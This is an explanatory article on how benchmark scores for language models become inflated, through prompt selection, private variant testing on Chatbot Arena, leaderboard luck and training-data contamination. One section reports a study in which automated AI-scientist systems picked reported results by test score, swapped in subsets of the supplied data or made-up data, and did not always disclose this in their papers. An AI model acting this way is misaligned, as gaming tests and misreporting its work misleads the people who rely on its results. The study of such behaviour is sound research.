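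Averaged over models and budgets, the highest score on the shortlist with random search exceeded the researchers' reference value by 3.06 points on Math and 1.90 on Law. With DSPy, the difference was 1.43 points on Math and 1.01 on Law.

These figures are not necessarily inflation, because the researchers calculated the reference from the same recorded answers, not from new questions. They used a *soft* selection rule, which gives every prompt on the shortlist a weight instead of choosing one. A prompt with score s (as a fraction) gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), and τ was 1 in these experiments. Suppose one prompt scores 40% and nine others score 30%. The best prompt gets a weight of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%, so the soft rule yields 31.1%, compared with 31.0% for a plain average. A search that found a prompt much better than the rest would therefore show a large excess over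 this reference even without inflation.

The largest excess in the experiments, 5.19 points, came from random search on Math with the smallest budget. Even if the ten prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of ten would gain only about 1.9 points by luck on 1,251 questions at these models' typical scores. Most of the 5.19 points must therefore come from a real difference between the best prompt and weaker ones on the same shortlist.

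Another comparison in the paper gives a better estimate of the inflation. The researchers split the questions in half at random, picked the best prompt on one half, scored it on the other half, and averaged the scores over ten such splits. Like the maximum, this method picks one prompt, but it scores that prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it. Subtracting this average from the maximum leaves the soft rule out of the comparison.

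| Questions and tuner | Maximum minus reference | Split-half winner minus reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | 3.06 points | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Math, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

By this estimate, the inflation was about 0.8 points in all four cases. The true figure is probably a little lower, because it is harder to identify the best prompt from half the questions than from all of them.

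In an appendix to the paper, the researchers compared each method with a target suited to its own selection rule and reported a much smaller number, with the maximum only 0.22 points too high. They treated the observed scores as the true ones, drew new samples of questions from the same pool, and checked how often the search would pick an inferior prompt. This measures the points lost by picking the wrong prompt but leaves out the luck in the winner's own score, so it doesn't show that the inflation was 0.22 points.

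The choice of reference also affects whether tuning appears to beat the default prompt. On Math with random search, the maximum agreed with the soft-rule reference in only 21 of 44 cases. When judged against its own target, it gave the right direction in 165 of 176 cases across both subjects and tuners, as many as the researchers' method. The first comparison matters little to a company that plans to use the single best prompt.

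### Choosing and scoring on different questions

The researchers call their remedy SIREN. It works in five steps:

1. Tune on one set of items, then freeze a shortlist of configurations.
2. Take a separate pool of items and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every configuration on the first half, and use those scores to set the weights.
4. Score every configuration on the second half, and take the weighted average.
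5. Repeat with new random splits (ten in the experiments) and average the results.

To calculate error bars, SIREN randomly reweights the items many times and measures how much the final estimate changes. An item can affect the estimate through the weights in one split and through the held-out score in another, and the calculation includes both effects. It doesn't require repeating the search, which would usually take the most compute.

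The soft weights are used because a rule that picks one winner will flip between two nearly tied configurations from split to split, and the usual formulas don't account for this variation. In the simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time for a single winner, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time for the soft rule.

The drawback is that few people deploy a prompt by drawing one at random from a shortlist. On Law questions with the model Qwen3-8B, the researchers ran the search ten times, using two random seeds on each of five tuning samples. The prompts that the tuner returned averaged 35.2% on a further set of questions, and the soft rule from one search scored 34.7%. The 95% interval for this half-point gap ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether the soft rule is a good stand-in for the prompt a company would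 use.

A developer who will ship a single prompt needs only to tune on one set of items and report the score on another, although a single split makes poor use of a small test. Averaging over many splits helps and takes little extra computation when the answers are already saved, but the average describes the selection procedure more than any one prompt.

### Automated researchers that choose by test score

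Software increasingly does the searching. AI-scientist systems use language models to propose a research idea, write the code, run experiments and draft the paper, and they may try many variants before reporting one. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which result to report by looking at test scores.

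The researchers invented a task so that no model could have been trained on it before. Each item is a sequence of colored shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. The systems ran complete projects on this task. From each project's logs, the researchers took five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They gave both versions to the part of each system that picks the most promising experiment, ten times for each of 20 projects.

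A system that chose by validation results would choose the same way both times, since those results hadn't changed.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

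Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. The tiny p-values that Luo and colleagues report somewhat overstate the precision, because the 200 trials reuse only 20 projects, but the shifts are too large for the exact calculation to matter. The reason the choices changed is less clear. An experiment that does well on validation data and badly on the test looks like a mistake, and a careful human might reject it too, though that would still be a choice based on the test. The study also doesn't measure how many points such choices add to a published score.

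The same team checked whether the systems trained on test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that a method that had not trained on the test data could not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. Yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. In these and a few other runs, the systems had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they made up, and the finished papers did not always disclose this.

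The team also tested whether a language model could detect when a system had chosen its reported result by test score and discarded the others. They gave the model 200 projects, half of which had this problem. With only the finished paper, it was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. With the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time, and the share of problem cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

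### Searches that learn from earlier scores

In practice, an engineer looks at the first few scores and uses them to write the next prompt. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can fit a test far more closely than choosing from a fixed list of candidates, the case considered so far.

Suppose a researcher submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions. She sees the total score for each set but never the correct answers. The best set will score about 56%. If she reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, the sets will average about 51.8%. If she then takes the majority vote of all 100 sets on each question, the combined answers will score about 64%. This gain comes entirely from using the 100 total scores, and the same method would score about 50% on new questions.

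With a fixed list of k candidates and N items, the possible error grows roughly with √(log k / N). When each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, with √(k/N). Few engineers would attack a test this way on purpose, but some prompt tuners are adaptive by design. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* lists several, including OPRO, in which a language model proposes new instructions based on the scores of earlier ones. A tuner that also receives the list of questions the model got wrong has much more information than one that receives only the total score.

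Computer scientists have designed ways to answer many such queries while revealing less about the hidden test items. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a program that sits between the analyst and those items. The program compares the scores on the training and hidden items. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with a little random noise added.

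Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder for competitions with a public ranking. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by more than a fixed step. If the previous best is 70% and the step is 2 points, a competitor who submits a 71% entry sees "70%" again, while a 74% entry is shown as "74%". This hides the small differences between poor submissions that the majority-vote trick relies on. It also limits how much a competitor can learn overall, since a step of 2 points allows at most 50 visible improvements between 0% and 100%.

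Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best reported score is then at most about (log(kN)/N)^(1/3), up to a constant. For 100 submissions on 500 items, that expression is about 28 percentage points, which is too loose a guarantee to be useful. The Ladder may do much better in practice than this worst-case bound. A more basic obstacle is that both methods need someone other than the developer to hold the answers. For many language-model benchmarks, the questions and answers are public, so a developer can score as many prompts as it likes in private.

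### Image recognition and Kaggle

Popular tests often stay informative even after thousands of researchers have tuned on them, although theory suggests they should become less so. The best evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers had for years compared their models on the same 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them.

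Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but the results fit a test that is harder for every model rather than severe overfitting. The models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and a gain on the old test went with an equal or larger gain on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old images, the later and more heavily tuned models should have lost more of their advantage.

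The preserved ranking doesn't completely rule out overfitting, because tuning that inflated every model's score equally would also preserve it. However, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the new images' extra difficulty to how Recht's team had selected them.

Recht's team wanted the new images to be as easy to recognize as the old ones. They showed each candidate image to about ten people and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it matched its label. Then they chose new images with the same mix of selection frequencies as the old test. With so few people per image, selection frequency is a noisy measurement. The new candidates came from the photo site Flickr, and many were poor matches for their labels, so when one got a high selection frequency, it was often by chance. High frequencies were more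 often accurate for the old images, because those had already passed one round of screening.

Engstrom and colleagues compare tuning on the test questions to sorting coins. If someone flips a large pile of fair coins ten times each and keeps the ones that landed heads every time, their records will look identical to those of two-headed coins, and only more flips will reveal the difference.

In a simplified model, they give the true selection frequencies of the Flickr images a Beta(α, β) distribution and those of the old images a Beta(α+1, β) distribution, which is shifted upward. After matching on n judgments per image, the new test is a mixture:

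new test = n/(n+α+β) × old distribution + (α+β)/(n+α+β) × Flickr distribution

With α = β = 2, 29% of the new test still resembles the unscreened pool at ten judgments per image, compared with the 9% that would at 40. Some mismatch remains for any finite number of judgments.

The team then showed the images to new judges, 40 per image. The new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones in the original measurements (73% against 71%), but a lower one in the new measurements (80.7% against 85.2%). After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an average drop of 11.7 points remained unexplained. That remainder includes any overfitting from years of reuse, as well as the effects of every other difference between the two sets of images.

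Here the winner's curse affects the people doing the checking, because they picked images for their high measured values. It could also affect an outside group that writes new questions for a language-model test. Suppose the group tries a pool of mostly hard questions on a few models and keeps those that look as easy as the originals. Some will have looked easy only by luck, so the developer's model will score lower on the new questions even if its original score was not inflated.

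Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions in which competitors can submit many times and see their score on one part of the test data, while the final ranking depends on another part that they never see. When organizers split the data at random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so a consistent drop from the first score to the second would suggest overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, despite the repeated submissions.

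### Does the good news apply to small language-model tests?

The size of the test set alone explains much of the ImageNet result. At 75% accuracy, a score on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.2 points, so picking the highest score adds little inflation. The next table shows the expected inflation from picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally good configurations, again assuming that half of the error variance cancels because the configurations are tested on the same items.

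| Test | Items | Assumed score | Inflation from the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 75% | 0.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro Math pool | 1,251 | 25% | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 70% | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 70% | 4.3 |
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 50% | 12 |

Inflation would be smaller if the configurations differed in quality, or if each one's score were averaged over several runs. Still, an amount of searching that is harmless on ImageNet can add several points on a test of 200 questions, which is often more than the gap between competing language models.

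*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* includes one experiment on a small coding test. The researchers compared 18 temperature settings for Qwen3-8B, used 100 tasks to cut them to ten, and scored those ten on the remaining 64. The highest score was about 3.1 points above the average obtained by picking the best setting on half of the 64 tasks and scoring it on the other half. The gap in the MMLU-Pro experiments was 0.8 points. A difference of roughly this size is expected, since noise is more than four times as large on 64 tasks as on the 1,251 questions used for MMLU-Pro. The 3.1-point figure probably overstates the inflation, because 32 tasks are very few for picking the best setting. The experiment also covers only one model.

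Kaggle competitors also have more incentive to avoid overfitting than developers who tune on a public benchmark. A competitor who overfits the visible score will drop in the final ranking, which uses hidden data, so she has a reason to limit her tuning and check her work on other data. A developer usually publishes the tuned score, with no later test on hidden data.

Some features of language-model testing limit this inflation. Rewording a prompt often changes few answers, so the scores of different prompts tend to rise and fall together, and picking the best one benefits less from luck. Messing's four prompt wordings changed MMLU accuracy by only 1.4 points in total. A developer who tries a handful of prompts on a test with thousands of items is therefore unlikely to inflate the score by more than a fraction of a point. The ImageNet and Kaggle results support confidence in that case, but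 they are weak evidence about an automatic search through hundreds of prompts on a test with 30 or 200 questions.

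## What does private testing of many model variants do to a published ranking?

Besides tuning prompts, a developer can train many slightly different versions of the model itself, enter them all anonymously in a public ranking, and release the one that does best. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), a website that ranks models by public vote.

### How votes become a rating

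A visitor to the site types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It converts these battles into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength β(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(j) − β(i)))

A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them to resemble chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64% of their battles, and one rated 10 points above wins 51.4%.

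The ranking has no fixed list of questions, so a model's rating depends on which prompts, opponents and voters it gets. If a model has n votes against equally strong opponents, its win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n, or about 347/√n rating points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. Ties make the error somewhat smaller. Each variant of a model collects its own votes, so the variants' sampling errors are mostly independent, unlike those of several prompts scored on the same items.

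### The 27 variants before Llama 4

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed a developer to test an unreleased model under an anonymous label, see its rating privately, and withdraw it at any time. The public leaderboard listed only models that people could use. A developer could therefore test many variants, release one, and leave no public record of the others.

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to count these hidden tests by collecting 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asking each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private models from academic labs.

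These counts are approximate because models don't always identify their makers correctly. But the site's operators confirmed that they had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release, as they had helped many other developers, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

Singh and colleagues never saw the variants' private scores, so the data show only that Meta could have chosen to publish the top scorer of the 27. Some later papers, including Messing's, say that it did, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Singh's team had an interest in the outcome because it ran its experiments through Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard.

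To see how much a developer could gain, the team simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest rating for different numbers of variants. The paper reports the gain inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while its description of the simulation gives about 50 points from 20.

The team also ran a test on the live site, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, under different labels. One copy received a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. The team then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These received ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

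Based on the published confidence intervals, the 17-point gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary noise. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably includes some real difference in what voters preferred. The test shows that a second attempt can produce a higher score, but two pairs of models are too few to estimate the average gain well.

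### How many points luck adds

The expected-maximum formula for repeated runs gives a better estimate. The table shows the inflation if all variants are equally good and the developer releases the highest-rated one. The table ignores ties, so its figures are slightly too high.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 | 2 |
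| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Two other estimates are close to these. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Messing resampled 4,676 real battles and projected a gain of 10 points for 27 variants with 3,464 votes each, the median vote count when a model joins the leaderboard.

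Messing also estimated the gain if a language model judged the battles instead of people. With one judge and one prompt, the gain rises to 41 points, because a single judge's biases don't average out over more battles. Averaging over several judges and prompts reduces the gain to 7 points.

Luck therefore doesn't explain a gain of 50 or 100 points, unless each variant has very few votes. For 20 variants to produce a 50-point gain, their ratings need a standard deviation of about 27 points, and vote noise after 3,000 votes accounts for only about 6. Most of the gain would have to come from variants that voters actually prefer. LMArena made a similar objection to the original simulation, which drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. The later version of the paper describes simulated battles instead, but the gain still depends on how much the researchers assume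 the variants differ.

Even 10 points can matter when models are close. If two developers have equally good models and one tests 27 variants while the other tests one, the first will come out ahead 27 times in 28.

Readers can't easily correct for this, because they don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) considers variants whose scores tend to rise and fall together, which gives the developer fewer independent chances to get lucky. Under its illustrative assumptions, 27 such variants require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a lead must exceed 1.64 standard errors for one variant, 2.3 for five independent variants and 2.8 for 19.

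The exact correction changed the verdict of an uncorrected test in 29.7% of a grid of hypothetical cases. It disagreed in 16.1% of them with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tries. Because the cases are hypothetical, these percentages don't measure how often real rankings are wrong. The paper concludes that hidden selection matters for only a small subset of otherwise clear gaps.

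### Which criticisms the operators answered

In their first reply, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the operators wrote that their policy stopped developers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", because the site published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison was rightly disappointed by this answer. If a developer sees 27 scores before choosing which model to release, the published score is still a selected one. The policy does ensure that the public gets the model that earned the score, provided the developer releases the same version it tested.

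LMArena's longer response makes a stronger case on several points. LMArena was right that the simulated 100-point gain didn't come from data on its site and that the two identical Aya models had overlapping confidence intervals. But the overlap doesn't resolve the complaint about selection, because a developer who picks the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from that noise.

LMArena also denied giving large companies preferential treatment. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if the site had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. This answers the claim that the rules were secret. But even if private testing is open to everyone, the comparison is fair only if developers test similar numbers of variants, and a small lab may not have 27 to test.

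The operators' most important argument was that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" as new people vote on the released model. How quickly depends on what happens to the old votes. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, so that the winner's rating is about 13 points too high. If the site combines those votes with 2,000 fresh ones, the remaining inflation is

13 × 3,000 / (3,000 + 2,000) ≈ 8 points

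The expected inflation is still about 3 points after 9,000 fresh votes. If the site discards the early votes, the expected inflation drops to zero immediately, but the rating is noisier at first.

LMArena changed its rules. In its response, it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy LMArena (2025) published that September drops the 10-model threshold and marks the score of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until it has "enough" fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many are enough or whether the early votes still count afterwards.

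By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had added rules for models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. The developer also can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

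These changes warn readers about scores that may be inflated and discourage developers from swapping models, but they leave private selection in place. The later policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit on the number of variants and publish every score permanently. According to TechCrunch, the operators replied that it "makes no sense" to show scores for unreleased models. That is a reasonable objection to listing those models in the ranking, but the site could still publish the number of variants tested next to the selected variant's score.

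### Votes and prompts as training data

Private testing also gives developers data. Each battle sends a real user's prompt to the model, and the vote shows which answer that user preferred. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka.

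To test whether the data help, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data. It then used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
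| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. The training apparently made the model better at this kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable.

LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could make the same gain on the live site. ArenaHard's model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's, but that agreement might weaken for models trained specifically on Arena data. Still, some benefit on the live site seems likely, because users often repeat each other's prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

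LMArena also disputed how the team counted open models. It said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's statistics, and that the team's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The dispute affects the argument about who benefits from the site more than the estimate of selection inflation.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. In the launch announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, wrote that the Maverick model offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* reported that this score put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

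The experimental version differed from the model that developers could download. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* quotes a TechCrunch report that pointed out the difference within days of the launch. On 8 April, Willison published LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the experimental model to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site. By 12 April, that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also warned that the score differences between models were often marginal.

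Meta didn't deny using a different version. The Technology Express quotes a Meta spokesperson telling TechCrunch that the entry was "a chat-optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena" and that Meta routinely experimented with custom variants. Critics also accused Meta of manipulating Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores more generally. A Meta executive denied this at the time, as Neowin reported.

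In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had improved them by using different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His account supports part of the wider accusation. He was leaving Meta to launch his own startup, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

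Meta and LMArena agree that Meta promoted a leaderboard score from a model it hadn't released. LeCun said Meta also used different models for other published benchmarks, and that claim rests on his account. He was a senior insider with good reason to know, but his interview remark doesn't establish which scores came from which models or how much they gained.

The fall from second place to 32nd compares two different models, so it doesn't measure selection inflation. The experimental version may well have deserved its high rating from Arena voters, but the problem was that people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

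Picking the best variant separately for each benchmark inflates a table of results more than picking one variant for the whole table. Suppose a developer has five equally good variants and reports ten benchmarks, each with 1.5 points of independent noise. If it reports all ten scores from the variant with the best average, that average is inflated by about 0.55 points. If it reports the best variant's score on each benchmark, the average is inflated by 1.7 points. If the variants really do have different strengths, the table can be even more misleading, because no single model may be able to match it.

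### The top score is inflated even without private testing

Even if every team tests one system once and reports the result honestly, the system in first place will tend to have been lucky, because readers pick it out for having the highest score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this inflates the top scores on several leaderboards.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-repair tasks. In a February 2026 snapshot, its leaderboard had 173 entries, each a combination of a model and a scaffold. Two tied for first at 79.2%, both using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus but with different scaffolds.

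The researchers estimate the leaders' luck by creating many imitation leaderboards from the real results. Their method, called an m-out-of-N bootstrap, works like this:

1. Start with a table that shows which of the N tasks each entry solved. Here N is 500.
2. Draw m tasks at random, allowing repeats. The researchers set m to N^0.9, which is 268 tasks.
3. Rank all the entries on those tasks and find the winner.
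4. Subtract the winner's score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks. The difference measures how lucky it was in this draw.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by √(m/N), or 0.73, because a leaderboard with 500 tasks has less noise than one with 268.

The result for SWE-bench Verified is 0.9 points, so the leaders' adjusted score is 78.3%.

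An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. If two systems are equally good but one happens to lead by a point in the real results, the ordinary bootstrap treats that lead as real, so the same system wins too many of the draws and the estimate of luck is usually too small. Smaller draws are noisier, so closely matched systems change places more often. The mathematical proof requires the number of tasks drawn, m, to become a vanishingly small share of the total, N, as the test grows. Drawing 268 tasks out of 500 makes the noise only 1.4 times as large, so the correction is likely to be incomplete in practice.

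To check the method, the researchers split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, ranked the entries on one half, and scored them on the other. On average, the first-place score was 2.38 points too high before the adjustment and 0.73 points off after it. They also simulated leaderboards that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true scores. In these simulations, the adjustment reduced the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error on a single leaderboard fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The method can remove a bias that appears across many leaderboards, but it can't measure how much luck raised a particular winner's score.

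The size of the adjustment varies widely between benchmarks. The table shows six of the 14.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Top score | Adjusted score | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | Requests from real users | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Following instructions | 805 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 of 208 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
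| Tau2 Telecom | Customer service | 114 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 of 7 |
| Tau2 Airline | Customer service | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| LiveBench Instructions | Following instructions | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |

Across all 14, the adjustments range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceed one point. The largest are on tests with only 50 tasks. Tau2 Telecom is also a small test, but its adjustment isn't large because one system is clearly ahead, so luck rarely decides the winner.

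The last column groups entries that the test can't reliably put in order. For each entry, the researchers find the range of ranks it occupies in the middle 80% of the draws. Starting from the top, they add entries to a tier as long as all the ranges in the tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, each of the two leaders finishes first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-place entry finishes first in 26%. The leading tier has 13 entries, and it would have 29 with 99% ranges.

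### Were the record scores real improvements?

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues point out that seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. They recommend that anyone claiming a new record lead by more than that amount.

This comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether each record was a real improvement. The 0.9 points apply to the leaders in February 2026, not to earlier record holders. More importantly, the previous leader's score was inflated too. If both scores were inflated by the same amount, the difference between them would be unbiased.

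Comparing the two systems task by task gives a more direct answer. A 0.8-point increase is four extra tasks out of 500. Suppose the new leader solves 32 tasks that the old one missed and misses 28 that the old one solved. The standard error of the difference is about √60/500, or 1.5 points, so a 0.8-point increase could easily be chance. The evidence would be stronger if the systems disagreed on only four tasks and the new leader solved all of them, although random variation between runs could still explain that.

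The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a larger population of similar tasks and that the set of entries is fixed. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 code repositories, so the tasks are not fully independent. When Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the adjustment was 1.16 or 1.20 points, compared with 1.12 in the same check without the allowance. Grouping by repository makes little difference, but all three figures exceed the headline 0.9, so the estimate is probably accurate only to within a few tenths of a point. The formal proof also assumes that entries fall into groups with exactly equal true scores, which the researchers describe as a simplification.

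The adjustment covers only luck in which tasks the test contains. It doesn't cover run noise or contamination. It also leaves out any variants that developers tried privately, because the table of results includes only published entries. If a team tested 20 scaffolds on these tasks and submitted the best one, that would add to the 0.9 points.

### What fresh votes and items would show

A variant that won a private test may have been better than the others, luckier, or both. Fresh votes can help separate these, because only a real advantage will persist. The next table shows a hypothetical developer who tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each and picks the one with the highest rating. It compares that variant's expected lead over the average variant in the original votes and in entirely fresh ones.

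| How much the variants truly differ (standard deviation) | Lead in original votes | Lead in fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 13 points | 0 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 |
| 26 points | 54 | 51 |

A variant that led only by luck falls back to the average when retested. If the variants differ a lot in quality, the winner keeps nearly all of its lead. So a large gain from private testing can be mostly real, even though a small one may be entirely luck.

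For a single model, the result will often be unclear. The difference between two independent ratings with 3,000 votes each has a standard error of 9 points, so a fall of 13 points is 1.4 standard errors. A model tested just once would fall that far about 8% of the time. An average fall of 13 points over ten such releases would be 4.5 standard errors, which would be hard to dismiss as chance. Arena has both the early and the fresh votes for each model it tests before release, so it could publish both ratings. It would also need to adjust for changes in its users and their prompts, for example by checking whether the ratings of models never tested privately had moved over the same period.

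On a benchmark with fixed questions, testing on new questions serves the same purpose as collecting fresh votes. If Xu and colleagues' estimate is right, we would expect the SWE-bench Verified leaders to score about 78.3% on 500 new tasks of the same difficulty. A rerun on the original tasks wouldn't reveal this inflation, just as it wouldn't reveal inflation from prompts tuned on the test questions. Even with new tasks, the expected drop of 0.9 points is too small to detect for one system, because the difference between its scores on two separate sets of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

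Fresh votes also can't show whether a model is better at anything besides winning votes. A variant tuned to please Arena's visitors will probably please the next group of visitors too. More votes on the experimental Maverick might well have confirmed its rating of 1417, but people who downloaded the other version would have been no better informed.

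## How does contamination inflate a score, and why can an exact rerun miss it?

A developer who runs an evaluation once and publishes whatever comes out can still report an inflated score if the model's training data included the test questions or something close to them.

### What leaks into the training data

In the simplest case, the training data contains an exact copy of the test questions. Public benchmarks are posted on websites and in code repositories, and developers collect training text from the web in bulk. They usually search for copies and delete them, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this can miss a lot, including paraphrased questions, fragments of solutions, discussions of the problems, and synthetic data that hints at the answers. Such material can help a model almost as much as a copy. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of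 research on language models, reports experiments in which training on masked or otherwise altered test questions raised scores nearly as much as training on clean data from the same field.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that such near-copies were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, even though its developers had made strong efforts to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on items with the same meaning as the test items raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a comparison benchmark stayed flat. Training on a realistic number of near-copies also improved accuracy on other items from the same benchmark whose near-copies the researchers had held back, so contamination can raise accuracy even on questions that did not leak.

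### Why running the test again doesn't help

Suppose a model would solve 70% of a 500-item test if it had never seen any of it. Its training data included solutions to 100 of the items, and it now solves 90% of those. The inflation is the share of leaked items times the extra success on them:

100/500 × (90% − 70%) = 4 points

If the contaminated model averages 74%, an outside group that repeats the test with the same items and configuration will also get about 74%. Averaging 20 runs will only measure the inflated score more precisely. Unlike the luck in a best-of-k score, the advantage from contamination is stored in the model's parameters, so it remains in every run.

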